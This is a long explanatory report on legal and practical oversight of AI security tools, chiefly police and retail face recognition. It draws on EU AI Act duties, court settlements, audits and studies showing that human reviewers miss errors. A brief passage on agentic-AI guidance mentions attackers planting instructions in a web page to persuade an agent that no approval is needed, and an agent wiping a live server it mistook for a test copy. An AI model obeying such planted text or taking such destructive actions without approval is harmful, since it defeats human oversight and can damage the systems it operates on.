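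The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out an operator's duties. The operator must follow the creator's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and monitor how the system performs. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose, which for a face search would presumably rule out very poor images. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If it has reason to think normal use endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and tell the creator and the regulator.

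Police who search recorded images must follow extra rules. A force looking for a person already suspected or convicted of a crime must, within 48 hours at the latest, get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. If authorisation is refused, the force must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. Police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exempts the most common kind of search, in which an officer tries to identify an unknown robber from a picture, but tracing a named suspect through a month of station footage would need authorisation.

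Every such search, exempt or not, must relate to a crime, a genuine threat of one, criminal proceedings or a specific missing person. The police must record it in the case file, and they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output". How much that last rule protects people depends on the meaning of "solely". The Act does not specify what the additional grounds must be, so a lawyer could argue that an arrest no longer rests on the output alone if an officer glanced at the two photographs and agreed with the software.

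### What creators must do after the sale

The European Commission's *Article 72* gives legal force to the continuing duty that ethicists derive from a creator's knowledge and power. The creator of a high-risk system must have a written plan for monitoring it after sale, and must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from operators or other sources. Where relevant, the creator must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

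The monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's design requirements, such as those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. It is not a general duty to police customers. If a force uses the software to search for journalists, the problem may be the force's conduct, with the software working as designed. However, the Act's risk management rules cover reasonably foreseeable misuse and require the creator to take account of what its monitoring finds. If it found that several customers used a watchlist tool to track protesters, the creator would struggle to argue that further use of this kind was unforeseeable.

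Police customers do not have to share everything, because Articles 26 and 72 both exclude the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities. Osborne Clarke's copy defines this as operational data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if disclosing it could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings. A photograph from an open investigation would often qualify. But a force would struggle to justify withholding a monthly count of false alerts by threshold, race and sex on this ground, because disclosing it would rarely put a prosecution at risk.

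In practice, however, the police will decide first what is sensitive, and a creator can't easily challenge a claim about files it has never seen. The same exclusion limits what police must disclose to market regulators and data protection authorities in their case records and annual reports on face searches, although data protection authorities keep their separate powers under the EU directive on police data. Under the Act, creators therefore have a reasonable chance of spotting a faulty algorithm used by police, but a poor chance of spotting deliberate abuse. People who worry about private companies monitoring the police may well think this is the right balance if another body can inspect the files.

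Serious incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. The Act defines them as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The operator must immediately tell the creator, then any importer or distributor and the regulators. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the creator must report to the regulator as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the creator or, where applicable, the operator learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

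Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match a woman to a banned fan, and stewards break her arm as they remove her. The stadium must notify the system's creator at once. The creator has up to 15 days to report to the authorities, and may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. If the stewards had only questioned her for half an hour, a report would be due only if the episode breached obligations protecting fundamental rights, and people will dispute what counts as a breach.

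Where other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the creator of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires the creator to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of critical infrastructure under the NIS 2 Directive, an EU law on the security of essential services. A hospital whose security software wrongly cut it off might have to report the outage under NIS 2, even though the software was not high-risk and Article 73 did not apply.

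### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the design requirements and the main duties of creators and operators, including Articles 14 and 26. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponed rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

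Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new dates unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A creator therefore has a strong argument that it does not have to monitor its systems or report incidents before December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* fits this reading, since it lists the rules for Annex III systems under that date. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due only three months earlier, on 2 September 2027.

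That exemption for existing products may matter more than the delay. It covers every copy of a type and model, including those not yet sold. A supplier could sell its first copy of a shop face recognition system in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the high-risk rules. A significant design change ends the exemption, but it is unclear whether retraining the system's AI model always counts as one. Some suppliers may hold back a more accurate version to keep the exemption. Creators and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

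Some parts of the Act already apply to security tools. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The permitted uses need a basis in national law and normally prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Creators and operators must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

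The EU AI Act affects security-testing agents indirectly, because many of them run on general-purpose language models. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that supply the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The duty falls on the company that supplies the model, not on the firm that uses it to build a testing agent.

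### Police rules in Britain, Western Australia and Detroit

Britain has no law written specifically for police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. They also did not think it was enough that an officer checked each match before anybody intervened. An operator therefore has to investigate the software as well as have a person check its matches.

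The British government plans a dedicated law and a regulator able to pause deployments, but the plan imposes no duty on anyone until Parliament passes the law. The power to pause would fill a gap, because courts usually rule long after the event. Bridges, for example, began with cameras that had scanned a man in Cardiff in 2017. A regulator that noticed a rising rate of false alerts could stop the next deployment while it investigated. The power's usefulness will depend on whether the regulator routinely gets the figures, and the secrecy over the threshold for national database searches is a discouraging precedent.

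Under Western Australia's police rule, an alert alone does not justify an arrest. This rule has the same weakness as the EU's ban on decisions based solely on a match, because neither specifies what would be sufficient.

Detroit's rule is more precise because it arose from a specific mistake. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face search on a poor video still had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself picked him. He spent about 30 hours in custody. He settled his lawsuit in June 2024, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

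The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on the result of a face search, or on a search followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The police also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

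The line-up provision addresses an error that is easy to overlook. A witness who chooses at random among six photographs picks an innocent suspect one time in six. But if the suspect is in the line-up because software found that his face closely resembles the thief's, an honest witness may pick him far more often, whether or not he is guilty. Her choice is then not independent evidence, because it rests on the same resemblance that the software found. A phone record placing him near the shop would be independent, because its accuracy does not depend on his face. Detroit's is the only one of the three police rules that makes this distinction explicit, and it would be the most useful to copy, although it binds only one city for a limited time.

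### The order against Rite Aid

Regulators can also use general consumer law against careless operators. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in December 2023, when it announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the system raised an alert, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. According to the FTC's complaint, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

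Nearly all of the complaint concerns how Rite Aid managed the tool. The FTC alleged that the company did not test the system's accuracy before use, enrolled poor-quality images, barely trained staff on false matches, and did not track how often they happened. One of its suppliers had expressly refused to guarantee the accuracy of the results. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single enrolled person in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. No one could have visited all those shops in that time, so even a crude automatic check would have exposed the fault.

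The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar biometric system, it must tell the people it enrols, investigate complaints, test for errors and bias, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped the programme, which it called a pilot, more than three years earlier.

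The FTC's case against Rite Aid rested on a general ban on unfair business practices. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is close to a requirement for reasonable oversight, and it applied to Rite Aid without an AI-specific law. However, the FTC acted years after the harm, and the ban does not normally apply to police forces because the FTC regulates commerce. The settlement binds only Rite Aid, although other retailers can use it as a fairly specific list of what the FTC considered negligent.

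The FTC can use the same statute against creators, usually over claims they make about their products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which supplies face recognition software, of lacking evidence for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. A creator that makes no claims about accuracy is harder to accuse of deception.

### Guidance for agents that act on computer systems

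The EU's high-risk rules mostly leave out cyber agents. In May 2026, six government agencies from five countries published guidance on these agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies recommend that a person approve an agent's high-impact actions before it takes them, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions count as high-impact.

There are good reasons not to let an agent decide when to ask for permission. It can get that decision wrong for the same reasons it gets the action wrong. If it mistakes a live payroll server for a test copy, it will also judge that wiping the server is harmless. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page the agent reads to try to convince it that no approval is necessary. Those instructions cannot change a fixed rule outside the agent, such as one that forbids it to delete a backup without a named person's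 consent.

The drawback is that designers have to identify the dangerous actions in advance. The danger often depends on the target. Restarting a laptop is trivial, but restarting the computer that controls a ventilator could kill someone. A short list of forbidden commands would miss this difference, and a long one would cause approval fatigue. Ghanem's criteria, particularly whether someone can reverse the action, would help designers choose which actions to list. Speed is also a problem. If isolating a device counts as high-impact, Microsoft's default setting conflicts with the recommendation. If it doesn't, the recommendation permits automatic isolation even when a mistake could disconnect a hospital ward.

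"Designers" can include engineers at the company that operates the agent, as well as the creator. These engineers often connect a purchased agent to the company's email, servers and passwords, and only they know which server runs the payroll. It would make sense for the creator to supply a gate that the agent cannot bypass and for the operator to decide which actions must pass through it.

The guidance is advisory and carries no penalty of its own, but a court or insurer could treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. Computer-crime law may still make someone liable when an AI agent enters a system without permission.

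### The UN Guiding Principles

Creators have a wider responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles do not legally bind companies, but they are the most widely accepted account of a supplier's responsibilities to people who are not its customers. They apply to both cyber tools and face recognition.

A company's responsibility depends on how it is connected to the harm. If it causes or contributes to harm, it should stop, keep it from happening again and help provide a remedy. If it did not contribute, but the harm is directly linked to its products through a business relationship, it should still try to prevent or reduce the harm. For example, a police force might buy a face search tool and secretly use it to identify people at a lawful protest. If the supplier had no reason to expect this, it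 is probably only linked to the harm. If it adjusted the software to work better on crowds, knowing what the police wanted it for, it has probably contributed.

Under the principles, companies should carry out "due diligence", which means looking for actual and potential harm to people, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. They should do this for as long as they operate, since risks change. A company that finds abuse should use any leverage it has over the customer, such as threatening to withhold updates, and should try to gain more if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

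This goes further than Article 72, because it covers what a customer does with a tool that works perfectly. It also partly answers the objection that the user's free choice ends the supplier's responsibility. The supplier has a duty to act even when the customer alone is at fault, but in that case it does not have to provide the remedy itself. Enforcement is weak. The EU's directive on corporate due diligence turns parts of the principles into law for very large companies, but on the customer's side it covers the distribution, transport and storage of products, not their use. A police force's misuse of a search tool therefore falls largely outside the directive.

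### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives creators a financial reason to keep monitoring. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must have in place by then. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

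Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product was first sold. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from something still under the manufacturer's control, such as an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. This follows the argument that a creator's power over a tool justifies a continuing duty. A company that can repair a model remotely but fails to may have to pay for the resulting harm. An operator who substantially modifies the tool outside the creator's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

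A court can also order a company to disclose relevant documents to a claimant. It can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a creator that sold a high-risk system with no workable way to stop it could therefore face a compensation claim as well as a fine. A contract with the operator cannot take away the injured person's rights.

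The directive is less helpful to the people whom security tools most often harm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves. Someone held overnight in a cell after a false match could claim only if the experience damaged her health or property. Otherwise, she would have to sue the police under national law. A patient injured because defective security software disabled a hospital's equipment would have a stronger case, but the hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive because only natural persons can claim. The directive also does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside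 a commercial activity, so it leaves out much published attack code.

### Who must do what, and from when

| Who | What they must or should do | Does it bind? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators of high-risk tools in the EU | Design the tool so that people can oversee and stop it (Article 14) | Yes | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Operators of high-risk tools in the EU | Assign trained staff, monitor the tool, keep logs, report risks and incidents (Article 26) | Yes | Same dates |
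| Operators of remote face recognition in the EU | Have two people separately confirm a match before acting | Yes, unless the law exempts police, border, migration or asylum use as disproportionate | 2 December 2027 |
| Creators and public authorities with older high-risk tools in the EU | Bring the tools into line with the Act | Yes | By 2 August 2030 |
| Creators of high-risk tools in the EU | Monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Yes | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
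| Police in the EU | Avoid live face recognition in public, apart from narrow exceptions | Yes | 2 February 2025 |
| Creators of software sold in the EU | Compensate people for certain harm from defects, including missing safety updates | Yes, through national law | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Police in Britain | Obey a regulator able to pause deployments | Not yet; the government plans a law | No date until Parliament legislates |
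| Police in Western Australia | Make no arrest on an alert alone | As a police rule | Already |
| Police in Detroit | Find independent evidence before a line-up or an arrest | Yes, through a settlement that a court can enforce | June 2024, for four years |
| Rite Aid | Stop using face recognition for security; test and monitor any later system | Yes, for this company only | Settlement announced in December 2023; five-year ban |
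| Designers and operators of AI agents | Require human approval for high-impact actions, which designers define | No | May 2026 |
| Companies everywhere | Prevent or reduce human rights harm linked to their products | No | 2011 |

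## Does a person checking a match or an alarm catch the errors?

Most of these rules depend on somebody noticing when a tool is wrong. Police in Western Australia have published unusually full figures on how often reviewers see a wrong alert. Between June and October 2026 they trialled live face recognition, using cameras on or near a marked van to compare passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. The final totals below come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, and the earlier ones from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, which credits them to the police.

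| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8%, or one in 26 | 3.1%, or one in 32 |

The force publicises false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. That figure is correct, and it measures how unlikely the cameras were to flag a passer-by by mistake. But an officer who receives alerts doesn't deal with the million or more faces that triggered none, and about one alert in 32 concerns the wrong person. Because that rate is based on only nine errors, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.4% and 5.8%.

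The chance that an alert is wrong also depends on the crowd. With the same software and threshold, it can be much higher at a family event than outside a railway station. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts, presumably because fewer wanted people go to an agricultural show. If the system wrongly flags people at the same rate everywhere, about 6.5 per million faces, one or two of those 15 alerts would have been wrong, or roughly one in ten.

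Officers compare the images on a screen, along with the similarity score and conditions such as the lighting, before deciding whether to approach. Col Blanch, the police commissioner, said that officers arrested none of the nine people flagged by mistake and that every wrong alert led to a conversation, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). If so, the check on the screen caught none of the nine errors. Perhaps the force does not count alerts that officers dismissed on sight, but there can't have been many, because arrests, contacts with registered sex offenders, welfare checks and wrong alerts add up to 287 of the 292 alerts. That leaves five if no alert falls under two headings.

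The conversation worked because an officer who asks for a name and a driving licence learns something the camera could not record. But an innocent person still gets stopped, as Shaun Thompson was in London.

Civil liberties groups dispute how the force calculates its error rate. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia told the Guardian, as Infobae reports, that nobody will know the rate until the 122 people arrested have gone to court. That seems to be the wrong test, because a trial decides guilt, and the cameras may have correctly recognised a man whom a jury later acquits. He is right, though, that dividing by the number of faces scanned makes the error rate look low.

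An older British trial gives a rare measurement of how well people check matches on the screen. In their 2019 University of Essex review of the Metropolitan Police's trials, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the ten deployments. Only eight of the 42 matches proved correct, which the New Statesman describes as an error rate of 81%. Their report shows that officers rejected 16 matches on sight and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and of the 22 whom officers stopped, 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejections were right, officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or just over half. The software has improved greatly since then, but nobody has published a comparable count for the people who check it.

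### What experiments on face checking have found

People are poor at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, even though they readily recognise their friends in bad photographs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and a list of the faces that the software had ranked as most similar in a large passport database, and had to say which, if any, showed the same person. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points.

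The task is hard because the software searches a huge collection for the people who look most like the applicant, so any stranger on the list will look unusually similar to the applicant. Experience alone may not help because passport officers rarely learn about their mistakes.

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), in which 184 people rated how confident they were that each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed one person. The score below is the chance that a participant rated a random pair showing the same person higher than a random pair showing different people, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural memory for faces, and facial reviewers do quicker,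 less rigorous comparisons than examiners.

| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best of four algorithms | | 0.96 |

The best algorithm, from 2017, slightly outperformed the typical examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's gave a median score of 1.0, better than combining two examiners' ratings. People and software apparently made different mistakes, so averaging their ratings could correct errors made by either.

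Police can't assume they will get the same benefit. The examiners had three months and could use their usual tools, whereas an officer beside a camera van has perhaps a few seconds. The examiners also rated the faces without knowing the algorithm's answer, and the researchers combined their ratings with that answer afterwards. In ordinary police work, the reviewer sees a face because the software has already picked it.

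In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces on a similarity scale. Some worked unaided, while others first saw an identity decision supposedly made by a computer or by another person. Seeing a decision moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. The effect was the same for both supposed sources, although the volunteers said they trusted people less than computers at this task.

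The volunteers still examined the faces and could tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs as well as before, but when a pair was labeled a "match", they needed less resemblance to call the two faces the same. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder would therefore not solve the problem.

*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) tested something closer to real oversight. Across five experiments, people who saw the decisions of a system that was more than 90% accurate did better than people working alone, but worse than the system alone. They failed to correct many of its errors, including on pairs that most people find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions. The participants were not specialists, so the result is weak evidence about examiners, but many police reviewers are not specialists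 either.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, found that people missed a larger share of mismatched faces when mismatches were rare. Bindemann and colleagues did not find this effect in a 2010 experiment, so it may depend on the task. The effect would matter for a reviewer in Western Australia, who could see 30 correct alerts before a wrong one.

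All this work predates the algorithms police are buying now. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, which probably helps the public more than any improvement in reviewers could. However, its remaining mistakes are likely to involve close lookalikes and poor images, which are also the hardest for people to judge. Error rates from 2015 or 2018 therefore do not apply directly to newer software, and reviewers could now be catching a smaller share of its errors, even though there are fewer of them.

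### Automation bias and Green's critique

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. A person may follow a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer accepts a false match, or miss something because the machine raised no alarm, as when a guard with a weapon detector stops watching the screen himself. Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80% and 20% correctly. Reading scans differs from matching faces, but the radiologists were professionals doing their own job.

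Drawing on this kind of research, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to judge how good an algorithm's advice is or to know when to overrule it. The 41 policies he examined assume that they can. He also argued that these policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency or vendor can answer a complaint about accuracy by pointing to the human reviewer, who is blamed for bad results despite having the least control over them. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the job and that the proposed oversight works in practice, and then to submit that justification for public review.

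The charge about legitimacy fits what the British public thinks. In research for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, 81% of respondents agreed that police officers should manually review matches. Human review reassures people whether or not anybody has measured how many errors it catches. More people chose accuracy (53%) than officer training (35%) as what mattered most in regulating the technology, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

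Green's claim about ability is too sweeping for face recognition. Many of the policies he studied cover predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't look up, but a fingerprint or a passport can usually settle who someone is. The officers in Perth caught all nine known errors after they had spoken to the people. Green's argument is much stronger for a reviewer who only looks at the same two photographs as the software. His proposed remedy still makes sense, since a force with effective reviewers should have no trouble showing that they are effective.

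### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, then 26, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, where he says he has never been. Thames Valley Police's software had matched him to CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage, according to the New Statesman. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says he spent nine hours in custody. It also mentions a roofer from Harlesden in London who ended up in court because of a mistaken match.

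The software made the mistake, and several people failed to catch it. The operator who normally checks a match before investigators see it has to compare an unfamiliar face with a lookalike chosen by software, the error-prone task that White and colleagues studied.

Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded that force's super-recogniser unit, told the magazine that Thames Valley has about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them. He trains super-recognisers himself, so he has an interest in their use. He also points out that people made about 80% of the Metropolitan Police's 10,431 identifications from images in the year to March 2025, and software made 2,126. Those figures don't include how many identifications were wrong. Asking a super-recogniser would probably have improved Choudhury's chances, though super-recognisers' median score in the Phillips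 test was 0.83, well short of perfect.

The investigators had the best opportunity to stop the error. They could look for facts that did not depend on his face, such as where his phone had been that night or whether he had any connection with Milton Keynes. Neither the New Statesman nor Big Brother Watch mentions any other evidence against him. Living 100 miles from the burglary did not prove him innocent, but it was a good reason to make those enquiries before going to his door.

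### The bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers apparently caught the error, but armed police came anyway. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a bag of crisps when Omnilert gun-detection software running on the school's cameras flagged him. The principal told parents in a letter that the school system's security department had reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it. The BBC reported that the principal had missed the cancellation. She contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him.

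The reviewers judged the picture correctly, but their check failed to prevent harm because the principal could act on the alarm before, or without, learning their verdict, and nothing required the police to confirm that the alarm had not been cancelled. The school system needed a rule that nobody calls armed officers about a camera alert until the reviewers have confirmed it, or at least a way for a cancellation to reach everyone who got the alarm.

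Such a rule would cause a delay that a real gunman could use, and its length would depend on staffing. A school could reasonably lock its doors on the first alert but wait to call armed police until somebody has looked at the picture. Omnilert and the school superintendent both said that the system had worked as intended, because it had flagged something for people to check. That is fair as a description of the software, but odd when the whole arrangement ended with a boy in handcuffs. Their claim illustrates Green's point that a human reviewer can make a tool harder to criticise.

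### How many wrongful arrests are there?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, keeps the best-known count of people wrongly arrested after police relied on a false face match. In April 2026 it described Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth publicly known case in the United States, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Officers in Oklahoma arrested her in 2021 on a warrant from Maryland, where a facial recognition search had linked her to bank fraud. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

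Fourteen is a minimum. A case reaches the list only if the person learns that police used face recognition, which investigators do not always disclose, and then finds a lawyer or journalist who makes the case public. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor offence to get out of jail may never appear on the list. A case can also take years to become widely known. Williams's took about five years from her arrest.

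Like the incident databases, the list leaves out bad matches that reviewers rejected, and nobody knows how many American searches produced it, so it cannot show how often reviewers fail. The cases are more useful for showing how errors get past reviewers. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least 15 American police departments had arrested people after a software match without finding independent evidence against them. The same step was missing in Choudhury's case.

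### What British audits and inspections found

The ICO has audited how British police use face recognition. Its auditors reviewed policies and records, interviewed staff and watched demonstrations. They did not test how many false matches the reviewers catch, so their ratings cover only how well a force manages the technology.

The ICO had completed five audits by August 2026. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports "a mixed picture" and makes 107 recommendations. Forces generally had a documented legal basis, and live use complied better than searches of stored images. Matters needing urgent attention included senior oversight, staff training, records of what personal data forces use and share, and checks that the systems are accurate and treat groups fairly. The forces accepted 93 recommendations fully and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition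 use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

Audit ratings differed a good deal between forces. South Wales and Gwent received a "high" rating, the best available, for their searches of stored images, with only limited room for improvement, according to the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025). South Wales had lost the Bridges case, so outside pressure may have helped. Greater Manchester's searches of stored images received only a "limited" rating, because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

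The regulator's audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the regulator rated the force "reasonable" overall but made 29 recommendations. The three urgent ones all concerned searches of stored images. For live recognition, the force did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it. Without those records, it cannot compare how well trained and untrained officers check matches.

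The police inspectorate's report of the same month looked more closely at what investigators do with a match. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* states that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they must corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that inspectors found cases where investigators had acted without corroboration. It also describes a Home Office survey of 779 people who use the national database, in which nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. About a third either thought that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, which it does not, or were unsure.

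Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey, and they may not be typical. But they had all received access to the database, so one would expect them to know the rules better than the average detective who gets a match by email.

Inspectors could not establish whether the known bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Forces often lacked the information to tell how well they were using searches of stored images. The Home Office has chosen a new algorithm from the company Idemia for its planned national system, which should reduce false matches. The inspectorate wants that system and mandatory training in place by December 2027.

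### Judging before seeing the score

The experiments suggest that a reviewer should compare the faces and record her opinion before she sees the software's score. Under Western Australia's procedure, officers instead consider the similarity score when they assess an alert. The Phillips study shows how much the score can add, but it adds most when the person's opinion is independent, and a reviewer who has already seen a score of 0.93 can't easily ignore it.

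Hiding the number is not quite enough, since the reviewer still knows that the software picked this face. The order of a candidate list matters too. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners lists of possible matches from a computer search and secretly moved the true match up or down. The examiners missed it more often when it was near the bottom, and their false identifications clustered near the top. Police could shuffle the candidates and mix in a few faces that the software had scored as poor matches. This would take little effort at a desk but is less practical in the street, where an officer has to decide before the person walks away.

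### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Eurasia Review proposes that investigators test a match by asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime if the software's suggestion were removed from the file. Detroit's settlement imposes much the same requirement. The test suits a search for an unknown suspect. If a camera recognises someone already wanted on a warrant, police have grounds for arrest and only need to confirm who he is.

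A short calculation shows why this does more than another look at the photographs. Each check multiplies the odds that a match is right by the share of true matches that pass it, divided by the share of false matches that pass it:

new odds = old odds × (true matches passed ÷ false matches passed)

Suppose that four in five matches are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. A reviewer who passes 90% of true matches and 50% of false ones multiplies the odds by 1.8, to 7.2 to 1, so about one in eight of the matches she passes is still wrong. If she mostly follows the software and passes 95% of both, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and her approval doesn't make a match any more likely to be right. Now suppose that investigators also check phone records, which place 80% of the real offenders near the scene but only 2% of the lookalikes. A record that places the suspect there multiplies the odds by 40, which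 raises the first reviewer's 7.2 to 1 to 288 to 1.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. A lookalike who lives beside the burgled house would easily pass the phone check. The requirement will also stop some correct arrests, because one real offender in five fails the phone check in this example. Police cannot give Choudhury back his nine hours, but they can usually keep investigating an offender who fails the check.

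### Planting errors to test the reviewers

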